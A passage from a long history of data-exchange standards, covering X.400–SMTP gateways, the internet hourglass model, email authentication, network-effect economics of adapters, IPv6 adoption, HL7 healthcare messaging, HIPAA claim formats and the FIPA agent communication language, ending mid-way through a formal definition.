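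If the buyer marked an unsupported request, such as proof of delivery, as critical, the gateway refuses the order and reports that it could not deliver it. Otherwise the gateway ignores the request and passes the order on. Kille warns that a message crossing between the systems several times, as mailing-list messages often did, ends up with roughly the services of plain internet mail.

The gateway improved between 1986 and 1998, mostly because internet mail improved. An extension called MIME gave internet messages a structure for attachments, and another added standard delivery reports, so the gateway could then translate those X.400 features into internet equivalents.

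A different adapter, at the transport layer, lost much less. Rose and Cass wanted to run OSI applications over TCP/IP so that people could try them before OSI's own lower layers were ready. An OSI application sends requests to the layer below it to open a connection, send data and close the connection. The adapter, specified in RFC 1006, accepts the same requests and carries them out using TCP, so the application needs no changes. The adapter opens a TCP connection to port 102 on the other computer. Because TCP delivers a continuous stream of bytes, while OSI sends data in separate units, it wraps each unit in a packet that shows where the unit begins and ends.

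Rose and Cass left out the settings for quality of service and sent urgent data over the same connection as other data. They conceded that this was "not faithful to the spirit" of the OSI standard. These were small losses, because TCP and OSI's transport layer did nearly the same job. The mail standards X.400 and SMTP differed more, and a gateway between them could not carry over features that only one of them supported.

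RFC 1006 was meant to ease the move from TCP/IP to OSI, but it may have hindered that move because people could now run OSI applications without installing OSI's network.

### The hourglass

Engineers often draw the internet as an hourglass, with many applications at the top and many kinds of cable and radio link at the bottom. Almost everything passes through IP at the narrow waist.

*The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (Akhshabi and Dovrolis, 2011) simulates protocols that appear, compete and die. In the model, a protocol's value is the sum of the values of the protocols in the layer directly above that use it. Two protocols in the same layer compete if enough of their users overlap, and a protocol worth much less than its competitor will probably die.

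If email, the web and file transfer are each worth 1, a network protocol that carries all three is worth 3. A rival that carries only email is worth 1 and probably dies out, because email also runs on the larger protocol. A protocol that carries only telephone calls survives, because no other protocol carries them. Over many rounds, this competition produces the hourglass. Protocols near the top are specialised and share few users, so they seldom compete. Those near the bottom are so general that their values are similar, so none can easily displace another. Values vary more in the middle, where a few protocols eliminate the rest.

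The model assumes the layers already exist and randomly selects which protocols each new protocol will run on. It leaves out price, licences and governments. It can therefore explain why one protocol came to dominate the waist, but not why that protocol was IP rather than CLNP, which could also have done the job.

In *On the Hourglass Model*, Beck (2019) argues from logic that the less a middle layer guarantees, the more technologies can provide it, but the fewer applications it can support. Satellite links can carry IP because it requires only a best effort at delivery. If IP guaranteed delivery within a tenth of a second, many satellite links could not carry it. Beck advises choosing the weakest guarantee that still supports the applications people consider necessary. The trade-off follows from the definitions, but the advice also assumes that designers know the necessary applications in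 advance and that people will adopt a layer because many technologies can provide it. The second assumption is plausible, but it can't be proved by logic.

A thin middle layer lets almost anyone connect because it doesn't cover details such as pieces, boxes or late delivery. That is a drawback for two companies trading parts, which need to agree on those details.

### What email left out

SMTP also had no way to check who sent a message. A computer could give any return address and the receiver would accept it, which did little harm on a research network. Thaler and Aboba find that security flaws seldom hold back a new protocol, because attackers mostly ignore it until many people use it. SMTP was already widely used by the time spam and forged mail became serious problems.

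Repairs came slowly. Sender Policy Framework, first published as an RFC in 2006, lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail, from 2007, adds a signature. DMARC, from 2015, lets a domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that passes neither check. Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders in February 2024, more than 41 years after SMTP's specification. A receiver that required signatures in 2007 would have rejected most legitimate mail, so the change had to wait until enough senders were ready and mailbox providers were large enough to impose it. The checks still only tie a message to a domain, so spammers can pass them by registering their own domains.

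The X.400 email standard specified security services by 1988, but it never carried mail on the internet's scale, so nobody knows whether those services would have stopped spam.

A second problem built up in the software that reads messages. Internet engineers had a rule, first written into the IP specification in 1980, to be strict in what they sent and liberal in what they accepted. The rule made sense when specifications were rough and getting connected mattered most. Kille's 1998 rules apply it to dates. A gateway has to cope with various illegal ways of writing a date, and if it can't read the date at all, Kille recommends inserting the current time, so the message gets through with a date its sender didn't write.

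*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023, RFC 9413) argues that this tolerance does damage over time. If existing programs accept a faulty message, the program that sends it never gets fixed. Later programs then have to accept the fault too, and it eventually becomes a de facto part of the standard. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some widely used servers dropped the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty extension. The standard allowed such messages, but browser makers had to avoid sending them.

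Thomson and Schinazi recommend rejecting faulty messages with a clear error and continuing to fix both the specification and the software. They think strictness matters most in a protocol's first years, because later programs inherit the behavior of early ones. Their advice depends on being able to update the software, and some equipment can never be updated. The Internet Architecture Board, which published their document, approved it with "broad but not unanimous" support, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere.

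### TCP/IP, email and the four questions

Email lets strangers connect. A buyer who finds a seller's email address can write to it immediately, without reading a guide or exchanging test messages first. No EDI user could do that. The operator of a new mail server now has to set up authentication first, but only once rather than for each partner.

The receiving software also acts correctly, because it has little to do. TCP only has to deliver the right bytes in the right order, and a mail server has to put the message in the right mailbox. A person does the rest, so if the order for 500 parts arrives by email, nobody reserves stock until someone reads it.

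According to Russell, TCP/IP became the de facto world standard in the mid-1990s. Nearly all email between organisations now travels over SMTP.

Email and IP both have many independent implementations, but email has been easier to upgrade. MIME messages are still valid under RFC 822, so people could send attachments without waiting for everyone else to upgrade. IPv6, the newer version of IP, needs changes at both ends of a connection and in the network between them. Engineers defined it in 1996, but in 2013 it carried only about 1% of internet traffic.

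## 1985 to 2012: Economists explain when one standard wins and what adapters do

The slow spread of IPv6 is an example of a problem economists began to model in the 1980s. A standard becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, which economists call a network effect. A company choosing between two standards therefore has to guess which one others will choose, while they are guessing too.

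### Why a large firm may refuse

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built a model in which buyers' expectations about the size of each product's network help decide the outcome. Several firms sell equally good products, and each buyer buys at most one. Buyers form their expectations first, and the firms then decide how much to sell, taking those expectations as given. Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which the expectations turn out to be right.

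The price a firm can charge is *p* = *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*. Here *A* is what the most eager buyer would pay for the product with no network, *y* is the network size buyers expect, *v*(*y*) is what a network of that size is worth to each buyer, and *z* is the number of units all the firms sell in total. Production costs nothing, and a firm earns most when the number of units it sells equals its price.

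Suppose two firms have *A* = 10 and *v*(*y*) = 5.5√*y*, which are illustrative values rather than Katz and Shapiro's own. If the products don't work together and buyers expect firm 1 to win, firm 1 sells 16 units at a price of 16 and makes 256. Firm 2 would have to charge 10 + 0 − 16 = −6 to make a sale, so it sells nothing. Its product is just as good, and if buyers had expected firm 2 to win, it would have sold the 16 units and firm 1 would have sold none.

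If the products become compatible, a buyer of either can reach everybody. Each firm then sells 12.5 units at a price of 12.5 and earns about 156. Their combined profit rises from 256 to 312.5, and buyers gain as well. But firm 1's profit falls by about 100, so it has reason to refuse. Katz and Shapiro conclude that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while small firms tend to want it.

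Firm 2 could persuade firm 1 to accept compatibility by paying it 120 out of its own gain of 156. If the firms can't make such payments, firm 1 can veto a joint standard, because both firms must agree to it. But firm 2 can build an adapter alone, and will do so if the adapter costs less than 156.

Firm 1 may then try to stop the adapter from working. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how Atari built an adapter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, and how Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip. A less drastic firm could instead allow adapters but make them expensive. *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) finds that the sole supplier of a technology may have an incentive to do this.

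*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* presents another model, in which an established firm and a newcomer do agree to sell converters cheaply unless network effects are very large. Both firms earn money from the converters and face less pressure to cut prices.

### Finding the tipping point

A simpler example shows how users can get stuck with an old standard. Suppose 100 companies already exchange orders, and a newcomer has to choose between an old standard and a new one. By itself, the old standard is worth €10 a month to the newcomer. The new one is worth €30 because it handles late-delivery terms properly. Either standard is worth another €1 a month for each company already using it.

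If *x* companies use the new standard, it is worth 30 + *x* to the newcomer, and the old one is worth 10 + (100 − *x*). The two are worth the same at *x* = 40, the tipping point. Above 40, each newcomer picks the new standard and makes it more attractive to the next, while below 40, newcomers keep picking the old one.

A free adapter could pass half of the network benefit in each direction, for example because it translates quantities and prices but loses delivery terms. A company on the new standard would then get €1 for each company on its own standard and 50 cents for each company on the other.

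| Companies on the new standard | Old, no adapter | New, no adapter | Old, with adapter | New, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €110 | €30 | €110 | €80 |
| 30 | €80 | €60 | €95 | €95 |
| 40 | €70 | €70 | €90 | €100 |
| 100 | €10 | €130 | €60 | €130 |

The adapter lowers the tipping point from 40 to 30. An adapter that passes a share *s* of the benefit puts the tipping point at 50 − 10/(1 − *s*), which reaches zero when *s* is 80%. Above that share, the first newcomer gains by choosing the new standard even if everyone else is on the old one.

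If only companies on the old standard can use the adapter, they can reach the new network without leaving the old one, and the tipping point rises to just over 53.

Without an adapter, a market that starts with everyone on the old standard will stay there, although a newcomer would get €130 a month instead of €110 if everyone were on the new one. Farrell and Saloner found in 1985 that companies with the same preferences can escape this trap if each knows what the others want, because the first to move can count on the rest to follow. If companies are unsure what the others want, one that would be willing to follow may be unwilling to go first.

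### When adapters help and when they hurt

Electricity supply is the standard case of an adapter helping a new technology to win. Many customers in American cities were already wired for direct current, but alternating current was easier to send over long distances. The rotary converter turned one kind of current into the other, so a company could generate alternating current and still serve customers whose equipment needed direct current. In the terms of the earlier example, this lowered the tipping point. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, study the converter's part in the replacement of direct current by alternating current between 1890 and 1910.

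Farrell and Saloner's 1992 paper showed that adapters can leave users less compatible than they would have been without them. People had previously assumed that adapters would let users keep their preferred technologies and still enjoy one large network, according to Choi's *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (1995).

This can happen even with a free and fairly good adapter. Suppose 80 car-parts companies and 20 aircraft-parts companies each have a favourite standard, worth €30 a month to them, and the other group's standard is worth €10. Each company again gets €1 for every company on its standard, counting itself this time. With no adapter, the aircraft companies are better off using the car companies' standard, so they get €110 each and the car companies get €130 each.

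If an adapter passes 85% of the network benefit, the aircraft companies choose their own standard instead, because each now gets 30 + 20 + 0.85 × 80, or €118 a month. Each car company loses part of the benefit of reaching them and drops to €127. The 20 aircraft companies gain €160 a month between them and the 80 car companies lose €240, so the group is worse off. Each aircraft company considers only its own €8 gain, not the €3 that each car company loses.

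With a perfect adapter this loss would disappear, so the two results are consistent. Adapters help most when users want to move to the same standard but can't do it all at once. They are more likely to do harm when they let a group that would otherwise have joined the others keep its own standard.

Someone also has to pay for the adapter. Choi studies two-way adapters, which help users of both the old and new standards no matter which group buys them, so each group would rather wait for the other to buy. Suppose an adapter costs €1,000, interest is 1% a month, and two companies a month join the new standard. An adapter is worth 50 cents a month to an old user for each new company it reaches. Buying one early costs the old user €10 a month in interest, so it isn't worth buying until the new standard has 20 users, which takes ten months. If the old users pay, the best time to buy for both groups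 together is after five months. In Choi's model, they always wait twice as long as they should because they ignore the benefit to the new users.

Adapters can also make a market unstable. *Modeling the Dynamics of Network Technology Adoption and the Role of Converters* (2010) presents a model of competing network technologies, tested by simulation, in which converters can reduce the total number of users. They can also keep the market from ever reaching a stable state, whereas it always reaches one without them.

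### Address translation keeps IPv4 going

IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for every phone and computer. Its successor, IPv6, has more than anyone is likely to need. But while engineers were still designing IPv6, others developed network address translation, which lets devices share IPv4 addresses.

A home router does this by giving each device a private address that works only inside the house. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, picks an unused port number and records both in a table. When the reply arrives at that port, the router uses the table to forward it to the laptop. Thousands of devices can share one public address this way. An outside computer can't normally open a connection to the laptop, because the router has no table entry for it, but people who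 only browse the web rarely notice.

Address translation of this kind works within IPv4, so it isn't an adapter between the two versions. It delayed IPv6 by removing most of the reason to switch. In the earlier example, this is like cutting the new standard's value from €30 to €10, the same as the old one's. The tipping point then rises to 50 companies, and a two-way adapter no longer lowers it.

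A separate kind of translator does connect the two versions. Mobile carriers with more phones than IPv4 addresses could give a phone only an IPv6 address and translate its traffic to and from IPv4 websites. This made it practical to adopt IPv6 before the rest of the internet had. By 2025, almost thirty years after engineers defined the protocol, close to half of Google's users reached it over IPv6, according to Google. The share of all internet traffic is harder to measure. Most networks still have to support IPv4 as well.

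### Committees and races

If the market gets stuck or splits, companies can meet and negotiate. In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compare negotiation with a race in which one company commits to a standard and hopes the others follow.

In a race, two rival companies risk committing to different standards at the same time. Suppose each has a one-half chance of committing in any round. In a quarter of rounds both commit and the market splits, in half only one commits and the other can follow, and in the remaining quarter neither commits and they try again. The race therefore ends in a split one time in three. In a committee, neither company commits until one gives way, so a split is less likely, but both have a reason to hold out. Farrell and Simcoe summarise the trade-off by saying that committees reach a common standard more often than races but take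 longer.

In the 1988 model, companies can also negotiate while remaining free to go ahead alone. This mixture is faster than a committee by itself and splits the market less often than a race. An outsider can also help by ending a deadlock. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, find that even a neutral party that doesn't know which proposal is better can improve on both waiting and picking at random.

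In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, final version 2012), Simcoe used the records of the IETF to test whether committees slow down when more money is at stake. People from private companies made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. Companies submitted and debated drafts in public, so Simcoe could follow 2,601 drafts from first version to last.

Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of .com and .net addresses on each working group's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing the ratio with delay would be misleading, because companies might crowd into groups with harder technical problems. The IETF also publishes documents that go through the same review but don't become standards, so people have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe therefore measured how much more delay rose with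 commercial interest for standards than for these documents.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, adding nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days, and the average non-standard document took 595. The effect was larger for protocols near the top of the stack, which are closer to the products companies sell.

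The comparison is imperfect because authors can turn a disputed standard into a document that isn't a standard. To check for this, Simcoe used words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft to predict whether its authors had intended a standard. Commercial conflict also can't explain the whole slowdown, because delays grew by 31 days a year for the other documents, compared with 49 days a year for standards.

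### Do the models fit AI agents?

Network effects apply to agent protocols, since a protocol is of little use to a buyer whose sellers don't support it. Expectations should also matter a lot while use is low, which gives companies a reason to announce well-known partners early.

Katz and Shapiro's assumption that each buyer chooses only one product fits agent protocols less well. An agent can support two protocols, much as a shop can accept several payment cards. Farrell and Simcoe call this multi-homing. In the first example, a company that supported both standards would get the new one's €30 and still reach all 100 companies on the old one. That is worth €130 a month before the cost of the second standard, so it beats using the old standard alone if that cost is under €20. Nobody has to wait for a tipping point before adopting the new standard, and two agent protocols could coexist for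 a long time.

The models also treat every user as equally valuable. A supplier that makes a third of its sales to Walmart will adopt AS2 if Walmart requires it, regardless of how many other companies have. If a few large buyers or shopping platforms dominate trade between agents, their choices will matter more than the number of users each protocol has.

The cost and quality of adapters are fixed in these models, but both may change quickly if language models can write adapters. A cheap adapter isn't necessarily a good one, and the economic models overstate the value of bad ones. In the example, an adapter that passes on half the network benefit is always worth something. But if it silently dropped the late-delivery clause from one order in twenty, it could be worse than having no adapter, because the companies would have to check every order.

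Simcoe's result probably applies more strongly to agent protocols than to the early internet. The IETF began in 1986 with mostly academic and government researchers and worked for several years before commercial interests became strong. Companies with products to sell have written agent protocols from the start. These protocols also sit near the top of the stack, where Simcoe found that private-sector participation added more delay than lower down. Even the IETF took an average of 774 days to produce a standard, which is about as long as MCP has existed.

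## 1987 to 2011: Hospitals connect their systems one interface at a time

Hospitals had trouble sharing data even internally, because the laboratory, pharmacy, X-ray department and billing office often bought their computers from different makers, and each needed data the others held. Much of that data was electronic by the late 1970s, but staff could still have to retype it into a patient's record, according to a history from the consultancy Ringholm. Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards body formed in 1987 and named after the top layer of the OSI model, wrote a message standard to fix this. Version 2 of that standard became the most widely used way to exchange health data.

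### A potassium result in version 2

Under version 2, a system sends a message when something happens, such as a patient's arrival or a finished test. Even one new system may need several kinds of message. The hospital in *Smart hospital* used seven to connect a cardiology system, including messages for admissions, orders, results and charges.

Like an X12 document, a version 2 message consists of segments, and each segment has fields in a fixed order. Here is a shortened message from a laboratory to a clinic:

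```
MSH|^~\&|LAB|CITYLAB|EMR|CLINIC|201103011030||ORU^R01|88|P|2.3
PID|1||4711||SMITH^JANE||19600214|F
OBR|1|5501|9983|K^Potassium|||201103010915
OBX|1|NM|K^Potassium||5.9|mmol/L|3.5-5.1|H|||F
ZSP|1|HEMOLYZED
```

| Segment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MSH | Header: a test result (ORU), in version 2.3 of the standard |
| PID | The patient: number 4711, Jane Smith, born 14 February 1960 |
| OBR | The test: the clinic's order 5501, the laboratory's number 9983, blood drawn at 9:15 on 1 March 2011 |
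| OBX | The result: 5.9 mmol/L, against a normal range of 3.5 to 5.1; H for high, F for final |
| ZSP | A local addition: red cells in the sample had burst |

The last segment, ZSP, warns that red cells in the sample have burst. Burst red cells release potassium, so the patient's actual level may be normal. But ZSP is a Z-segment, a kind of extension that any site can define for itself. Under Version 2's rules, receivers skip segments they don't expect. If the clinic's software has no definition of ZSP, the doctor sees a high potassium result and no warning.

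A second laboratory could report the same result this way:

`OBX|1|ST|2823-3^Potassium^LN||5.9, hemolyzed||||||F`

This is also valid. The warning now gets through, but the laboratory has sent the result as text, so the clinic's software can't compare it with earlier results or detect that it is high. The test code has also changed from a local code to one from LOINC, an international list, so software that identifies potassium only as "K" won't recognise it.

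HL7 left these choices open because hospitals work differently from one another. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a comparison of HL7's standards, credits version 2's flexibility with letting institutions fit the standard to local needs, but also blames it for large differences between institutions. Grahame Grieve, one of HL7's leading contributors, wrote in a comment on the blog HL7 Watch (2011) that version 2 did well because it gave people loose semantics, and that it doesn't scale for the same reason.

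### An engine in the middle

Hospitals call the link between two systems an interface. Morin (2011), in *HL7 Interface Documentation*, puts the number at 50 to 100 per hospital and cites a 2008 survey in which 60% of hospital IT chiefs managed over 100 applications. Morin's company makes software for documenting interfaces, so it has no reason to understate the number. With so few interfaces for so many applications, most pairs evidently never exchanged data directly.

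The usual adapter is an interface engine, a program that receives messages from every system, rewrites them and passes them on. Almost every healthcare organisation has one, according to Study Corner's online course *The Integration Engine*. The laboratory can send each result once, to the engine, but somebody still has to configure the engine to produce the format each receiving system requires.

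That can be a lot of work. *Stepwise approach to establishing multiple outreach laboratory information system-electronic medical record interfaces* (Pantanowitz, LaBranche and Lareau, 2010) describes how Baystate Reference Laboratories in Massachusetts connected to doctors' practices that used at least a dozen different record systems. Messages went through the hospital's engine and then through an outside company's servers, which translated them again. Several of the record systems used different names and codes for the tests, so two-way connections needed a translation table for each practice.

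Standard billing codes would not have solved this. In the laboratory's table, three urine tests (specific gravity, albumin and pH) share the billing code 81003, so a program matching on that code alone could not determine which one the doctor had ordered. After building a connection, the laboratory also had to look at how its results appeared on the practice's screens. It had a legal reason to be careful. *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories* explains that US rules make a laboratory responsible for results arriving accurately at their final destination, even though it may have little control over the system there.

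*The Value Of Health Care Information Exchange And Interoperability* (Walker, Pan and colleagues, 2005) estimated the cost of these interfaces. It assumed $50,000 for each hospital interface, $20,000 for each group practice interface, and annual maintenance at 17.5% of the initial cost. With the HL7 messages of the time, a provider needed a separate interface for every outside organisation, or between eight and twenty in total. If everyone used the same formats and vocabularies, it would need only five, one for each type of organisation. A hospital with twenty interfaces would pay $1 million to build them and $175,000 a year to maintain them, compared with $250,000 and about $44,000 under full standardisation.

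"The Value of Health Care Information Exchange and Interoperability" estimated that full standardisation would eventually be worth $77.8 billion a year nationwide after costs, compared with $23.9 billion for messages that need translating. Messages that need translating would lose money over the first ten years. These estimates rely heavily on expert opinion, and the experts couldn't agree on which kind of interface would cost more, so the model uses the same price for both. The gap between five interfaces and twenty is more credible than the dollar estimates.

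Cost was also the most common complaint in a survey of organisations that pass records between providers, reported by HIT Consultant (2014): 74% named the cost of building interfaces, 64% named the difficulty of getting timely answers from the record systems' vendors, and 48% named technical difficulty. In a survey of more than 1,100 people who worked with HL7 interfaces, reported by HIT Consultant (2011), 42.7% of IT chiefs said their interface engine had capabilities they weren't using, which suggests that a lack of software wasn't hospitals' only obstacle.

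### Version 3 derives every message from one model

Some of version 2's inconsistency came from HL7 itself. According to *History of the HL7 RIM and HL7 version 3* (Spronk, 2022), each committee maintained its own segments without checking them against other committees' segments. In April 1996 HL7 decided to build a single Reference Information Model (RIM), from which the committees would derive every message in version 3.

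By 1999 the model had 130 classes, or kinds of thing, with 987 attributes. HL7 then cut it to fewer than two dozen classes by making them more abstract. In the reduced model, Jane Smith's potassium test is an Act. Jane Smith is an Entity who plays the Role of patient, and a Participation connects that role to the test. An order for a test and the completed test are both Acts, with different values for an attribute called "mood".

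To design a message, a committee in a field such as laboratory work narrowed the RIM to the classes that field needed, then narrowed those further for the particular message. Software turned the result into a template for checking real messages. Two committees that both needed to represent a patient would start from the same definition, and HL7 hoped this would end local dialects.

Grieve's *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (Health Intersections, 2011) gives an insider's reasons for the failure. HL7 had to do nearly all the modelling in advance because later changes were too costly, and the resulting models were too big to use without a large programme and highly skilled insiders. The design was independent of any technology, which only made it more expensive to implement. Grieve also thought that HL7 had not caused most of the inconsistency. A better model cannot make two hospitals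 run their wards the same way. HL7 also never found a compelling way to specify what each system should do when a message arrives, which belongs to the process layer.

Network effects also put version 3 at a disadvantage, as they do any newcomer. In *Is there a difference between a person and a door?* (HL7 Watch, 2006), the philosopher Barry Smith wrote that version 2 was ten times simpler and already widely implemented, and asked what the business case for version 3 was.

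### Records and the things they record

Smith's deeper objection, made with Ceusters in *HL7 RIM* (2006), is that the model confuses things in the world with records of them. Its documentation states that "there is no distinction between an activity and its documentation". It defines an Act as a record of something done, but gives surgery and physical therapy as examples. A LivingSubject is an organism, "alive or not", yet its only two states are normal and nullified, and nullified means that somebody created the entry by mistake.

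If two doctors each report a tumour in the same patient, a system based on the RIM can't easily tell whether the patient has one tumour or two. The RIM records observations of tumours, and tumours, unlike people, don't have identity numbers. *What do Identifiers in HL7 Identify?* (Ceusters and Smith, 2009) adds that such a system can't reliably count a patient's disorders or episodes of treatment.

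HL7's defenders had several answers. Mead Walker, who had led HL7's data modelling committee, thought the critics had found a philosophical puzzle but hadn't shown that it did any harm. Walker wrote to Smith that you can see whether someone has a moustache from the face or from a photograph. Smith replied that high blood pressure lasting several hours is different from a reading taken at 4:07 pm. William Goossen, whose answer appears in HL7 Watch (2006), said the critics should have looked at the message models derived from the RIM, which already had a way to link a disease to the observations behind it.

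The simplest reply came from Schadow, who co-wrote the 1999 redesign. *Schadow Response*, an email to Smith, suggests putting "information about" in front of every class name, which removes many of the absurdities. But Schadow also concedes that some of the reasons behind the model were "passed down only in oral tradition", a serious weakness in a standard that strangers are supposed to implement from the documents.

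Smith and Ceusters make a good case that the documentation was muddled, but they have much less evidence that its confusion of records with things kept hospitals from adopting version 3. Grieve's list of reasons doesn't include that confusion, though it overlaps with their complaints about how hard version 3 was to learn and implement. People also disputed how many users version 3 had. Defenders at a 2006 debate named working systems, but Smith's side reported afterwards, in HL7 Watch's *amia panel on future of hl7* (2006), that several of those systems used a version of the RIM altered to make it work.

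### National programmes and a document format

By 2011, according to Spronk, version 3 carried national exchanges in England, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia and parts of Canada, but few American organisations used its messages. Grieve also defended version 3, in Health Intersections' *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011). National programmes needed more than version 2 could reasonably do, he wrote, and "it wasn't easy, but they made it work". These programmes could pay for the specialists and tell everyone which options to use.

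England's programme had run for nine years and cost $18.7 billion when the government announced it was scrapping it, according to the blog CDISC Guru (2011), and critics attacked the choice of version 3, among other things. That criticism is hard to weigh because the programme involved far more than a message format.

The most successful part of version 3 was the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), which HL7 first published in 2000. A CDA document, such as a discharge letter or a referral, must contain text a person can read and can include coded data based on the RIM. A clinic could therefore start by displaying the text and process the codes later, if at all. Grieve thought CDA succeeded almost in spite of its version 3 parts, and had heard from many people who would rather have version 2 segments inside a web-like page.

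### The law picks a format for health claims

Around 2000, American health insurers and their partners used about 400 electronic formats for claims, according to the US health department, HHS (2000). A 1996 law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), had required the department to adopt standards, and in 2000 it chose X12 for most transactions. Insurers, claims clearinghouses and any doctor or hospital that sent these transactions electronically had to comply.

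Insurers then did what large retailers had done with X12 and issued their own profiles of the standard, called "companion guides". By 2011 there were more than 1,200, according to an American Medical Association count in HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2011). The guides covered matters the standard left open, such as when the insurer's system was available, how to connect to it, what security it required and which optional data the insurer wanted. One insurer might accept requests only through a clearinghouse, while another offered a direct connection.

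Even a correct reply could be of little use. When a doctor's office sent an X12 request asking whether a patient had insurance, the standard allowed one insurer to answer with a bare "yes" and another with full details of what the plan covered. Both answers complied with the law, but an office that got only a "yes" still didn't know what the patient would owe.

Supporting 1,200 guides can take less work than supporting 400 formats, because a guide changes details within a shared structure, while a separate format needs its own software. HHS thought the standards had reduced the burden significantly. But the legal requirement alone didn't produce uniform practice. Insurers wrote the guides and could have removed the differences between them, but most of the extra work fell on the doctors' offices that had to follow them.

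In 2010 Congress went further and required a single set of "operating rules" for each transaction. HHS issued the first rules, for insurance enquiries and claim status, in July 2011. Compliance was due by January 2013, more than sixteen years after HIPAA. The rules required insurers to report a patient's coverage and share of the cost for a fixed list of services, including dental, hospital and emergency care. They also set out how systems should connect. HHS pointed out that banks and credit card companies already relied on similar rules.

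### How far each standard got

Two systems could not exchange version 2 messages until someone had built an interface between them. "It is like we are starting from scratch every time," an executive at Intermountain Healthcare said of interfaces in 2014, as HIT Consultant reported. Hospitals that bought the same product still had to do this work, because each hospital sets up its record system differently. *Medical data integration using HL7 standards for patient's early identification* describes customisation as obligatory. Once the interface was built, though, the receiving software could file a result in the right record without anyone retyping it. Version 2 was widely used, mostly inside hospitals. HealthManagement (2006) reported that it was in use in more than 20 countries, and HL7 was the messaging standard in 68% of the projects in *Reviewing the integration of patient data*, a review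 of published work. Version 2 also coped well with new releases, because an older receiver can skip fields it doesn't know, but skipping fields is also how the warning about Jane Smith's blood sample gets lost.

Version 3 let organisations connect mainly where a national programme had already settled the details. Grieve observed that everyone who used it had treated it as a kit for building their own standard, as they had with version 2. Its content was more precise, so software could act on more of it if someone had paid for the modelling. HL7 Watch (2007) noted that the RIM itself soon existed in several dialects. Few organisations outside the national programmes adopted the messages, and HL7 moved on to a simpler standard, FHIR. By the early 2020s, according to Spronk, only a few projects still used version 3 messages, and work on the standard had almost stopped.

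HIPAA claims did better on use and on moving to new versions. The law covered every electronic claim between the organisations it named, although Walker and colleagues found automation patchy, especially among smaller ones. It also set one date, 1 January 2012, for everyone to move from X12 release 4010 to 5010, which companies outside health care could put off. A later HHS proposal, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Administrative Simplification*, reported that many organisations found such deadlines hard to meet and that some blamed the lack of a consistent way to test beforehand. The law did less to help organisations connect with others they had not dealt with before. Before the operating rules, a doctor's office that could send a valid claim to one insurer still had to read the next insurer's guide.

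## 1990 to 2007: Attempts to standardise meaning and promises

HL7 never found a good way to specify what a hospital system should do when a message arrives. In the 1990s, researchers working on software agents took on a harder version of that problem. They wanted programs to be able to make requests, offers and promises to programs that other people had built.

The first agent language with many users outside the group that designed it was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) presents it as the communication part of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a project that the US Defense Department's research agency began around 1990. KQML's designers borrowed the idea of a speech act from philosophy. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise as well as uttering a sentence. Every KQML message therefore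 starts with a performative, a word such as "ask" or "tell" that identifies the act.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, published a rival language in 1997. It had the same syntax as KQML but different performatives.

### The order as a FIPA message

Here is the buyer's opening message for the 500 parts, in a simplified form of FIPA's language.

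```
(cfp
  :sender          buyer-agent
  :receiver        seller-agent
  :content         ((action seller-agent (sell AB-500 500))
                    (and (price-each 4.00 EUR) (deliver-by 2027-03-01)))
  :language        FIPA-SL
  :ontology        machine-parts
  :protocol        fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id order-7001
  :reply-by        20270202T120000000)
```

The performative, `cfp`, is a call for proposals. Other performatives include `request`, `propose`, `accept-proposal`, `refuse` and `inform`. The content language, here FIPA-SL, sets the grammar of the content field. The ontology defines the words in that field, such as "sell" and "deliver-by", for a particular trade.

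FIPA standardised a small core of about twenty performatives and largely left the ontologies to users, so understanding a message could still depend on an ontology that FIPA hadn't standardised. FIPA (2000) illustrates the call for proposals with an agent that wants to buy 50 boxes of plums. The content of its message is `(sell plum 50)`, which doesn't mention boxes. A receiver would need the "fruit-market" ontology named in the message to know that the sender wanted 50 boxes rather than 50 plums.

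The message also names a protocol, the contract net, which Smith and Davis originally developed. In the version that FIPA (2002) standardised, the buyer sends the call to several sellers with a deadline. Suppose one refuses, one doesn't answer, and one proposes €4.20 and 12 March. The buyer doesn't have to wait for the silent seller, because a proposal that arrives after the deadline counts as rejected. The buyer then sends `accept-proposal`, which commits the seller without further confirmation. The seller later reports that the task is done, or sends `failure` if it couldn't complete it. A buyer that wants to haggle can use an iterated version and send a revised call, perhaps for €4.10.

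This describes bargaining better than X12 does, because every implementer knows when an offer becomes binding. But although a proposal binds the seller, no matching rule commits the buyer to pay. A seller that delivers on 18 March can report that the task is done, and the protocol sets no standard consequence for the six-day delay. The buyer can cancel, which roughly means that it has lost interest and wants to end the exchange in a way both sides accept. FIPA expressly left out the effects of cancelling, along with other "real world issues".

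### Nobody can inspect a belief

FIPA also defined in formal logic what each performative means. If the seller's agent informs the buyer's agent that a statement φ is true, for example that the parts left the warehouse on 12 March, the definition is:

```
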